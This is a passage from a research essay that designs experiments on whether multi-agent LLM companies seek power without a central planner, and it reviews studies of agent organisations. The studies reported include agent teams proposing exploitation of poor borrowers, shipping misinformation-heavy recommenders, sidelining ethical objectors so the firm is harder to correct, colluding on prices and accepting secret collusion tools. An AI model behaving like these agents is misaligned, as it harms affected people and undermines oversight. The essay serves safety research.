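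The researcher should also test in the other direction, starting from the bottom version and giving the mission to the purchasing agent alone, with everything else unchanged. If trapped suppliers become much more common, the experiment can evidently detect a planner when there is one. Without this check, finding no change down the ladder might only mean that the firm's work never rewarded planning.

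### Asking a copy

A manipulation check measures whether an experimental change did what it was meant to do. Here it has to show that the workers don't know the whole goal. Asking them is risky, because a purchasing agent asked about the firm's five-year objective may start thinking about it.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) published a solution to this problem in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a social world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, their software copied each agent, including its character description and full memory, and tested the copy outside the running world so that the original was not disturbed. They used the copies to measure things like personality, but the same procedure would work for questions about a company's goal.

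In the mixer firm, the researcher would first ask the copy what the company is trying to achieve and why it thinks so, then have it choose between four possible objectives. The researcher should draw the true objective at random before each run, since otherwise a copy could be right just by guessing "maximise profit". Fresh copies, with the same role prompt but no history, should answer the same questions. An agent that knows nothing about the objective will pick the right one a quarter of the time. If fresh copies score 25% and copies from the run score 60%, information about the goal leaked during the run. If both score 60%, the role prompt already reveals it.

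The open answers need a scale, which could be as simple as this:

- 0: no idea
- 1: something true of almost any firm, such as "make money"
- 2: the actual objective
- 3: the actual objective, with an account of how the agent's own work serves it

The people or models that score the answers should not know which version of the company produced them.

A second technique from Alisch and colleagues could help locate a leak. They gave agents the memories or character descriptions of other agents. Across twenty pairs, either change moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. A researcher could give the purchasing agent's notes to a fresh agent and repeat the questions. If the fresh agent can name the objective, the notes contain the clue.

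A worker that answers correctly may have known the goal all along, or the question may have prompted it to put the pieces together for the first time. So the researcher should also search the messages and private notes that the workers wrote during the run.

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports such a search, though for awareness of a hidden orchestrator rather than of a goal. In one version of the experiment, the orchestrator secretly edited the messages of four workers who believed that everyone was equal. The plan allowed for fewer than 20% of workers to identify the orchestrator. A keyword search found 16 hits in 260 combinations of worker and turn (6.2%), but inspection showed that all were false alarms. The word "censored", for instance, came from a discussion of Tiananmen.

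The limit counted workers and the result counted turns, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but this makes no difference here because there were no genuine hits. A bigger problem is that a keyword search misses a worker that expresses its suspicion in other words. For the mixer firm, the researcher could plant twenty differently worded statements of the goal in copies of the logs and count how many the search finds. If it finds only eight, then finding nothing in the real logs is very weak evidence that no worker suspected the goal.

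### Leaders that nobody appointed

Even if the workers start as equals, one of them may take over the coordination and replace the orchestrator that the researcher removed.

How often a leader emerges depends heavily on what counts as a leader. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split data between agents that had to solve a problem together, such as finding the largest number in a list when each agent held only part of it. They counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, which happened in 22% to 28% of runs, depending on the type of task. Wang and colleagues looked for instructions instead. Of 707 runs of teams that shared a forum, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate, and one agent gave most of them throughout the run in only five.

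The two findings are compatible. An agent that collects everyone's numbers and adds them up can receive many messages without directing anyone. Liu and colleagues also gave their agents hints about the structure of each task, which may have suggested gathering information in one place. Instructions given seem a better measure of whole-goal planning than messages received, and by that measure leaders were rare.

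They do exist, however, and Wang and colleagues read one of the five runs in full. Five agents were trying to locate the source of a groundwater contamination. Agent 4 found a much better solution, and eight minutes later agent 2 thanked it, divided up the next tests and told each teammate which to run. Over the next five hours, agent 2 settled disputes, declared some directions closed to everyone and wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates. At one point it told agent 4 to wait, and agent 4's rate of submissions fell by more than half. The team finished fourth out of ten, so the leadership did not obviously help.

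Agent 2 led for about five of the twelve hours, so a researcher should check for leaders in each part of a run as well as over the whole. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, describes agents in that year's autonomous-agent incidents that began to direct others although nobody had assigned roles. It calls this only temporary delegation, since the record shows no stable rank or control over resources. In many cases the agents followed shared conventions, but in others they fell into conflict and overwrote each other's work.

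Message counts are unreliable in a firm as small as the mixer company. If twelve messages go to three workers at random, one worker will receive more than 1.5 times the average in about 20% of runs. Liu and colleagues' agents sent around thirty messages each, so chance is less of a problem there.

*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) uses a causal measure instead. For each agent $i$ it computes

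$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \left| \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial O_i} \right| - \left| \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial O_j} \right| \right),$$

where $a_j$ is the action of agent $j$ and $O_i$ the state of agent $i$. The first term is how strongly the others' actions respond to agent $i$, and the second is how strongly agent $i$ responds to them. The agent with the higher value leads. These derivatives have no direct equivalent for agents that exchange text, but a researcher can approximate them by restarting the company from a saved state, replacing one worker's latest message with a neutral one and counting how often the others place a different order. Language models vary from run to run anyway, so some restarts should leave the message unchanged to show how much of the difference is noise.

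The designer can make leaders less likely to emerge. Job titles matter. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that changing the stated rank moved the stronger model's rate of deference by 39 percentage points. Mixing models is also risky, because *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that stronger models attract more of the communication when agents choose their own contacts. Even a number may act as a title. In Liu and colleagues' examples the collector was Agent 0, perhaps because copies of one model all default to the lowest number. Giving agents random names instead of numbers would avoid this.

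The leader test supplements the questions about the goal but can't replace them, because a leader doesn't always plan for the whole goal and a planner might never give an order. For example, the bookkeeping agent could steer the firm through the figures it chooses to report. If a leader emerges, the researcher should report the run separately instead of deleting it, since the workers may have produced a leader because the strategy needed one.

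### What else the orchestrator was doing

An orchestrator uses computing power, sends messages, improves the work and sometimes refuses to go along with a plan. Removing it also takes away all of these, and the loss of any one could explain why fewer suppliers end up trapped.

**Computing budget.** The amount of computing used can differ greatly between ways of organising agents. In Dochkina's experiment, a group of 16 agents needed 17 calls to the model with a coordinator, 16 when they acted in a fixed order and 32 when they first announced their intentions. Wang and colleagues found that team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as agents that worked alone.

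The simplest correction is to divide the orchestrator's token allowance among the workers. If the orchestrator used a quarter of the firm's tokens, each of the three workers gets a third more. The number of business cycles has to stay the same, or the workers could use the extra tokens for extra trials. How many tokens the workers actually use also matters, because a larger allowance may have no effect. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

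Another useful control is a single agent with the same total budget as the company. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked facts when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. A company might therefore find a strategy only because it used more thinking tokens. Shen and colleagues moved towards a fair comparison by asking their single agent to simulate a discussion between the same roles, and by giving it more iterations in the software tasks.

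The mixer firm needs two versions of this control. One agent gets the mission, so it is a whole-goal planner by design, and its runs show whether planning can find the captive supplier within the budget. The other gets only the three local targets. If the second agent traps suppliers as often as the company does, dividing the work between separate agents was not essential. The researcher should choose both designs in advance. *PACE* (2026), a comparison of coordination, extra samples and longer thinking, points out that one published set of results includes only the best single-agent score across several entries, which biases the comparison against groups.

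Wang and colleagues also tried teams with a manager, which did worse than the leaderless ones. But the manager replaced the shared forum, so the workers also lost contact with each other. We can't tell from this comparison which change made the teams do worse.

A placebo coordinator would help here. It occupies the orchestrator's place and relays messages without planning. There are at least three ways to build one, none of which seems to have a published test in a simulated company:

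- A program forwards each message unchanged, with the delay that the orchestrator would have caused. It certainly doesn't plan, but the workers receive less text than before.
- The same language model that served as orchestrator rewrites each message at the usual length, without access to the mission. It might start planning anyway, so it has to answer the goal questions too.
- A program replays instructions from another run. The workers get orders in a convincing style that have nothing to do with their situation. The source should be a run in which no supplier became dependent, or the orders may contain the very strategy under study.

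Fukui's experiment suggests that workers should be told the same thing about the placebo as about the real orchestrator. Among agents with long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator differed from groups with a visible leader by almost one standard deviation on an index of withdrawal into private monologue. On a separate code-review task, every group found at least one of the planted errors, so the difference did not show in the output. The hidden coordinator is not itself a placebo, because it edits what the workers write, and the two kinds of coordinator did somewhat different things. The study is a preprint by a single author, who registered it after collecting part of the data.

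*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) takes the neater approach of building a leader from a few separate actions, such as asking the group to explore, revise or accept an answer, and removing them one at a time. A leader written as one long prompt is harder to take apart, because nobody knows exactly which sentence produces which behaviour. The mixer firm's orchestrator could have separate modules for forwarding, scheduling, combining results and planning. The placebo would then be the same orchestrator with the planning module switched off.

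Splitting information between agents can make them much worse at their tasks, even if no planner is removed. On Liu and colleagues' hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data succeeded 73% of the time, while five agents that each held a fifth of it succeeded 22% of the time. A mixer firm whose performance drops that much may fail to trap its supplier simply because it can't place an order correctly.

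To control for the effect of poor work, the researcher can handicap the intact company. It keeps its orchestrator and its mission, but a program delays or misdirects enough of its messages that it delivers mixers as late as the reduced company does. If the handicapped company still traps suppliers and the reduced one doesn't, poor work doesn't explain the difference.

Removing an orchestrator removes one agent that might have objected. Hiding the goal may have a similar effect, since the agents that raised ethical concerns in Shen and colleagues' consultancies were the ones with broad roles. Some agents that objected then stopped receiving emails from the others. A company without a planner could therefore behave more ruthlessly just because no agent objects, or because the others don't hear the objection.

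Shen and colleagues measured part of this effect. Their single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded refusals, so refusals explained about 22% of the gap. However, the runs that remain after this exclusion may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would put the same reviewer in every version of the mixer firm. The reviewer would see each proposed contract, have the same power to block it, and report to a log that the workers can't ignore or switch off.

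### Can a worker be ignorant of the goal?

The most serious objection to this procedure is that language models can infer a company's goals even after the researcher deletes the mission statement. A purchasing agent, for example, can still infer that its employer would like to make money, beat its rivals and depend on nobody. The objection is stronger when the test is for power-seeking. Control over a supplier is useful for almost any objective, so a worker could plan to obtain it without knowing the firm's objective.

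Much of this is right. Every version of the ladder uses language models that have learned about profit, so the bottom step should not be described as a company without knowledge of its goal. But knowing that firms seek profit is different from choosing each order by its effect on this firm's position. Liu and colleagues' results show how wide such gaps can be. On their easiest tasks, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness, but only 62% of their answers were exactly right, so agents often had most of the pieces without combining them correctly. This is only modest reassurance, because those tasks were mostly arithmetic and stronger models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

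A better reply is to give the firm an objective that the workers would guess wrongly from general knowledge. Suppose that in half the runs the owners want the usual five-year profit. In the other half, they fear a shortage and want two healthy, independent motor makers to survive. The workers' local targets are the same in both. A captive supplier helps the firm make a profit but harms its owners' aim of keeping two independent makers.

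If the workers trap suppliers equally often in both kinds of firm, their behaviour doesn't depend on the firm's actual objective but comes from general business knowledge, local rewards or chance. In the second kind of firm, it isn't a strategy for achieving the company's goal. If they trap suppliers mainly when the owners would welcome it, information about the objective is reaching them, whatever they say when asked about it.

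The researcher can also give the profit mission to none, one or all three of the workers. If the workers already know everything that matters from their general knowledge, the share of runs with a trapped supplier should stay the same. If the share rises from, say, 10% to 40% as more workers read the mission, the written goal added something that the model's training had not supplied. If the share doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the mission might be useless or the workers might already know it.

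To test workers with no prior knowledge of firms, the researcher has to replace the language models. Simple learning programs, like those in the pricing experiment, could handle purchasing, contracts and pricing in the same simulated market. If they also trap the supplier, local rewards are enough to produce the pattern. However, they can only use moves that the designer listed, so they can test whether a path to that outcome exists but not whether agents would discover it.

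With these additions, the ladder can show that the strategy survived even though no worker had received the firm's objective, could name it better than a fresh copy could, or was directing the others. This is a narrower claim than "the company had no planner", but it would rule out the orchestrator and the written mission as necessary causes. It would also matter to a business that withholds its overall aims from its agents as a safeguard, because the safeguard would have failed.

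## What comparisons of organisational structures have found

No published study seems to have removed a company's orchestrator and then measured whether the company still gained power over anyone. Researchers have changed who directs whom, or how many agents share the work, but they measured other things, mostly ethics and output quality. Shen and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, which covers an AI consultancy and a software team.

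### The consultancy and the software team

The consultancy receives a request from a client and writes a proposal. Shen and colleagues based ten such requests on cases in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who keep refinancing their loans. The consultants email each other in rounds, and one of them, the communications director, writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent does the whole job.

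One agent working alone refused to target the bank's vulnerable customers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. A consultancy of agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, proposed finding borrowers in postcodes where households earn less than $45,000 and giving them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle. Some of these agents had raised ethical concerns, but in the final proposal the concerns had become advice to keep good records in case a regulator asked.

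The software team had two tasks. One was to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which misinformation attracts more views than real news. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. The researchers ran each consultancy request 15 times and each software task 50 times.

Refusals account for only a small part of the ethics gap between single agents and organisations in the consultancy. With Opus 4.1, the gap was 2.92 points, and it was still 2.27 when refusals were excluded. Refusals averaged 6.86 on the seven-point scale, but the proposals that single agents did write still averaged 5.75. For a request about painkiller sales, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

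Language models gave these scores using a rubric based on the constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. To check the scores, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing what had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording did not raise its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations' proposals 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72, while the automated grader gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85.

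The human and automated scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.566, where 1 would mean that both put the proposals in the same order. Each proposal had only one human rater, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the automated grader and how much from differences between people. The raters were also crowdworkers rather than ethicists. Even so, the gap between organisations and single agents is too large in both sets of scores to be an artefact of the automated grader, although its exact size is less certain.

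The organisations' higher business scores are harder to interpret, partly because the rubric for proposals takes marks off for moving to a "more ethical problem" than the client's. A consultant that declines to exploit poor borrowers therefore loses business points. Organisations with more agents also do more thinking, which may explain some of their advantage. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained organisations of up to nine agents, a single agent recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage when it could think for longer and both produced the same number of tokens.

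### Narrow jobs and broken products

Shen and colleagues attribute part of the ethics gap to narrow jobs. For example, consultants who had to search the web or project revenues did so without raising ethical concerns. For the news task, single agents built a system that combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs. Teams built a system with no explicit safeguards in 37 of 50.

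In one pair of runs, a single agent's recommender filled 20% of its list with misinformation and collected 2.7 million views, while a team's recommender filled 88% of its list and collected 4.1 million. One of the team's agents promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first.

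This looks more like a mistake than a strategy. The code might have been sensible for a list of articles for moderators to check. But because misinformation attracts views in this dataset, the mistake raised the business score, and a researcher who saw only the results would think the team had chosen profit over truth.

The sepsis task has the same problem, since the cheapest possible system sends everyone home. A test of unplanned strategy therefore needs a measure of success that a broken product can't improve. The mixer firm's profit would work if late or faulty mixers cost it money.

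### Did the shape of the organisation matter?

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with varying roles, contact lists and structures. Some were hierarchies, some had one agent at the hub, some were flat and some had random connections. In a regression, which estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. None of the structural features had much effect on the gap between organisations and single agents.

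This result does not rule out an effect from having an orchestrator. All 90 consultancies had a communications director who combined the others' contributions, which is part of an orchestrator's job. The researchers also varied the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics, from none to all. Consultancies with fewer such agents had better ethics scores and lower business scores. This effect was strong enough that it could have hidden smaller effects of structure.

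Other evidence suggests that structure matters for some models and not for others. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agent groups, measured how often agents carried out a set of 100 harmful requests. A Qwen model did so 17% of the time when working alone, 36% in a star, where everything passes through a central agent, and 22% in a mesh, where all the agents are connected. The choice of model was the best predictor of an agent's baseline safety, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out none of the requests when working alone. The comparison of structures comes from only one scenario.

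The cleanest structural comparison changes little more than the manager's authority. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write business reports about 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. For each laptop, one team's manager could send work back for revision, while another team's manager could only comment. The two teams used the same models in the same roles.

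The teams whose manager could only comment wrote slightly better reports, as judged by language models. Their reports averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the other teams, and were a little clearer. The first drafts were indistinguishable, so the difference arose during revision, when the writers added hedging words like "may" and "could". On reasoning tasks, however, *OrgAgent* (2026) found that a company-style hierarchy generally did better than flat groups and single agents. Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when a manager can verify the work, which is easier for a reasoning problem than for a business report.

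Their design would be a useful addition to the ladder in the previous section. Before replacing the orchestrator, the researcher could remove only its right to reject work and see whether suppliers still end up trapped. But the two managers in their study differed in what they read as well as in their authority. After each step, the manager with authority read everything the team had written, while the other read only the latest piece.

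### Newer models

A better-trained model might simply remove the difference between organisations and single agents. To test this, Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Opus 4.5 and fitted

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 (M \times N),$$

where $M$ is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. The gap between organisations and single agents is $\beta_1$ with Opus 4.1 and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with Opus 4.5. If the newer model is just more cautious in both settings, $\beta_2$ captures that and the gap stays as it was.

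The ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task, where Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 but single agents and teams improved equally.

The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its organisations did worse at business than its single agents. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published rules, differences appeared in only some scenarios. GPT-4.1 scored so poorly on ethics when it worked alone that an organisation could not do much worse. The single-agent baseline also matters in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that hand tasks to a subordinate, where even the most cautious of six models, a Claude model, refused only 59% of 49 hazardous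 tasks when it worked alone.

The gap narrowed with Opus 4.5, but this was not a trend. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran the two software tasks with five Claude models, about 30 times for each model and arrangement. The team now had one project manager and eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points the team scored below a single agent. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases the system catches, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

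| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a good result on one task is evidently weak evidence of a good result on the next. This isn't an independent replication, since several of the same researchers worked on both studies and all five models come from Anthropic.

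The sepsis result for Mythos Preview is so extreme that the product may simply have been broken. With the best arrangement that Srinivasan and colleagues tried, the team caught 84 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the ordinary team did. The ordinary team must therefore have caught at most 16% on average and sent the rest home. The scoring counts that as a large saving, but it is unlikely that any agent in the team was aiming for it.

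Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers held those three behaviours constant, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. In the news task they accounted for only 16%.

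The 84% figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so something else may have caused both the missing tests and the bad results. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but the outcome could still have influenced what it looked for.

The result fits the distinction between an orchestrator and a whole-goal planner, since an orchestrator that has seen the whole goal may not use it to direct the work. The project manager had read both the safety goal and the cost goal before dividing up the work, yet the finished system often ignored one of them.

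### A hidden orchestrator and a group without one

Fukui comes closest to removing the orchestrator, because his experiment includes groups without one. He compared five agents with a visible leader, five with an orchestrator the others didn't know about, and five equals. All 365 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about half, the group discussed an ethical dilemma, and in the rest it reviewed a software specification.

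The dilemma is extremely coercive. The agents live in a facility whose automated manager makes worse and worse demands over 15 turns, from political declarations to sexual disclosures, and finally tells them to choose someone to put out in the freezing cold. Fukui measured what he calls dissociation:

$$D = z(\text{monologue}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words})$$

The first term is the share of an agent group's actions that are private monologue, and the others are keyword counts. Each $z$ is the distance from the average of all runs, in standard deviations.

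Among groups with long ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator and those with a visible leader differed by 0.975 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Groups with a visible leader scored 0.315 standard deviations lower than groups of equals, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.88 to 0.24). With 25 runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in that comparison.

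The first result is less striking because much of it may come from the orchestrator itself, which the index pools with the four workers. The orchestrator is told in its prompt that members can't directly see its statements, so its use of private monologue is hardly surprising. Private monologue made up 44% of the hidden orchestrator's actions and 22% of the visible leader's. Among workers, it made up 11% of actions under the hidden orchestrator and 5% under the visible leader. If all five agents acted equally often, the orchestrator alone accounts for about half of the difference between the groups.

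The keyword counts are no more convincing. Groups with a hidden orchestrator used slightly fewer protective words than groups with a visible leader (about 141 per run against 150, based on the averages for each role) and nearly the same number of sexual words. The higher index therefore seems to come almost entirely from monologue. The index also treats protective words as a sign of dissociation, while the paper's title presents the suppression of protective behaviour as the danger. No human check established that the keywords measure what Fukui says they do.

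The work did not change, since every group found at least one of the planted errors. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss what is happening inside a group. That may be right, but his scoring was too generous to show it well. The scoring also recorded at least one hit in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors, because the agents discussed privacy and security anyway. It was still somewhat informative, since the counts for the two technical errors were much higher when those errors were present.

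Fukui filed his hypotheses one day after the dilemma runs had finished. The late registration matters less if, as he states, he began the analysis only after filing, but readers have only his word for that. A check at a less random setting of the model used only nine runs and found a similar but much less certain effect. The finding is worth replicating properly with other models and a less theatrical scenario. It is weak evidence that hiding an orchestrator changes how agents talk, and no reason to think that removing one changes what a company does.

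### Nobody took the goal away

In all of these studies, even the least directed version leaves the whole task in view of agents that could plan for it.

| Study | Least directed version | Where the whole task remained | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A flat consultancy | A common goal, and a director who wrote the proposal | Ethics and business value |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A flat team of eleven consultants | A shared task, and a director who wrote the proposal | Ethics and business value |
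| Fukui | Five equals | All five agents | Keywords, monologue and planted errors |
| Agachan and colleagues | A manager who can only comment | A shared record that every agent could read | Quality of the report |

These comparisons therefore can't show whether the planner view or the selection view is right. Most of the groups also had nobody they could make dependent on them. A consultancy's client, for example, is a fixed page of text, so the consultancy can recommend exploiting people but can't make anyone rely on it.

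Results from Srinivasan and colleagues' simulated consultancy leave it unclear whether flat or hierarchical teams score lower on ethics. Under prompts that put business first, flat teams of Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.81 points below single agents, and hierarchical teams scored 0.95 below. But much of the single-agent data was missing. In the four scenarios with complete data, the gaps were 0.68 for flat teams and 0.51 for hierarchical ones, so hierarchical teams scored higher. With a different language model as judge, the gaps were 0.74 and 1.22, so hierarchical teams scored lower.

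### The colleagues who stopped getting email

The observation that comes closest to describing power is from Shen and colleagues' consultancy, where objectors stopped receiving emails. The other agents passed their work to cooperating colleagues instead. The communications director, which gathered everyone's contributions, became less likely to write a refusal.

Whether this was an unplanned shift of power depends partly on whether control moved and whether the change advanced the firm's goal. Control did move, because the objectors lost information and influence over the proposal, and the firm became harder to correct from the inside. The change also seems to have advanced the firm's goal, since the organisations produced proposals that scored well on the business rubric. But the researchers don't count the exclusions or compare runs with and without them, so the evidence that excluding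 objectors helped the firm is their reading of the transcripts.

The remaining condition is that no agent excluded the objectors for the sake of the firm's goal, and the evidence doesn't show whether this holds. Every consultant was working towards the common goal, so one of them may have dropped an objector to get the proposal through. Alternatively, agents that have to send emails every round may simply write to whoever sends back something useful. The exclusion would then be a by-product of a local habit, like the purchasing agent's preference for cheap motors. It is a good candidate for an unplanned shift of power, but not an established case.

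An experiment could separate these explanations, though none seems to have been published. The researcher would add two scripted colleagues to the consultancy. One would object on ethical grounds, and the other would be equally unhelpful for a mundane reason, such as a backlog of work. Their replies would be equally long and frequent. If the agents' emails to both colleagues fall at the same rate, the agents are just avoiding unhelpful colleagues. If emails to the objector fall faster, the content of the objection matters.

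The researcher would then hide the client's goal and give each agent only a local target. If the objector still drops out of the conversation, the exclusion can happen without any agent having read the goal. Finally, in some runs a program could deliver the objector's emails to the communications director even after the other agents have excluded the objector. This would show whether the exclusion changed the proposal or whether the director would have ignored the objections anyway.

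Counting lost emails would still miss agents that keep their objections to themselves. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) placed 20 agents in discussions where 16 of them had been given private views against the group's norm. Across eight models, agents went along with the norm 64% to 94% of the time. If nobody is excluded in a simulated consultancy, the reason may be that nobody objected openly, so the researcher should also ask copies of the agents what they privately think of the proposal.

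Giving one objector some authority seems to help. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had the project manager appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought most teams' results close to those of single agents, and adding a written safety document made the improvement more reliable. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not work reliably, so the improvement can't come only from reminding agents to care about patients. In the consultancy with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the proposals' ethics score above the single agent's.

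## Ruling out strategy supplied by prompts, tools or training data

Even if the mixer firm has no orchestrator, none of its workers can name the goal, and the motor maker still ends up trapped, the researcher may have supplied the strategy by accident. The purchasing agent's prompt might include an instruction to win at any cost, or its role description might imply ruthlessness. A contract form with a box for "exclusive supply" might suggest the strategy. Even without these, the language model's training data includes text about captive suppliers.

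A researcher can control for each of these four sources. But every control also changes something else about the company, so a strategy can disappear for reasons unrelated to the source being tested.

### Two prompts, two price levels

The most detailed evidence on prompt wording comes from a pricing experiment. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning programs. The numbers here come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

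Two firms each had a pricing agent that ran on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the agent received its prompt, its cost per unit, up to 100 periods of market history and the notes it had written for itself the time before. It then updated the notes and set a price. The agents could not send each other messages. Every prompt gave long-run profit as the top priority, and the rest of the wording varied:

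- The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt told it to explore "possibly risky or aggressive options" as well. It added that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and that the agent should settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

Neither prompt mentions collusion, yet prices were above the competitive level with both. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price (1.47) and the monopoly price (1.92), and the profit gain on Calvano and colleagues' measure was 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. There were 21 runs with each prompt.

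Only one prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more, but both groups of agents knew this. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether it was true, those with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials. The prompt therefore affected what the agents did with the information, not whether they had it.

The agents' notes suggest how the prompts affected prices. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices steady and avoiding price wars, and those with the undercutting prompt wrote more about undercutting. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average, which is less than a tenth of the gap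 between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the other notes may also have affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions.

The two prompts differ in several phrases, so the comparison doesn't show which phrase mattered. A smaller experiment with auctions comes closer to changing one thing, because its two prompts differed only in a reminder. The first prompt reminded bidders that lower bids bring higher profits when they win, and the second that higher bids win more often. Over 12 runs with each prompt, bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value with the first and 0.6% with the second.

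It is less clear how much wording matters for newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt on GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43%, so high prices were not peculiar to GPT-4. But they did not run the undercutting prompt on GPT-5.2, so the evidence for a difference between the prompts still comes from GPT-4.

Each agent knew its own firm's whole goal, so this isn't an example of a firm without a planner; only the pair lacked one. The experiment does show that a phrase which doesn't sound strategic can determine how far a strategy goes.

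### Rewriting the instructions

The mixer firm needs several versions of each worker's instruction. For the purchasing agent, they could look like this:

| Version | Instruction | What a difference from the neutral version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Keep the average cost per motor low." | |
| Pressure | "Get the lowest cost per motor, whatever it takes." | Pressure to win calls up the strategy |
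| Ethics | "Keep the average cost per motor low and treat suppliers fairly." | The agent sees the strategy as unfair, or has become more cautious in general |
| Paraphrase | "Your job is to buy motors cheaply." | Wording matters even when the meaning stays the same |

Each instruction needs several paraphrases. If the share of runs with a trapped supplier varies from 10% to 50% between five wordings of the neutral instruction, a 20-point difference between the neutral and pressure versions is very weak evidence that the pressure had an effect. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should write the paraphrases, and other people should check that none of them changes the meaning.

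Fish and colleagues also multiplied all the money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, in equal numbers of runs, because a language model may not treat $2 and $20 alike. This takes no extra effort and would work just as well for motors.

Removing pressure from a prompt can reduce strategic behaviour, but the effect varies by model and by the tool on offer. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in two competitive games a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. They told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance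 fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight models (those anyone can download) that had accepted everything continued to do so. Testing only GPT-4.1 with the hints would therefore have suggested that the instruction caused nearly all of the behaviour.

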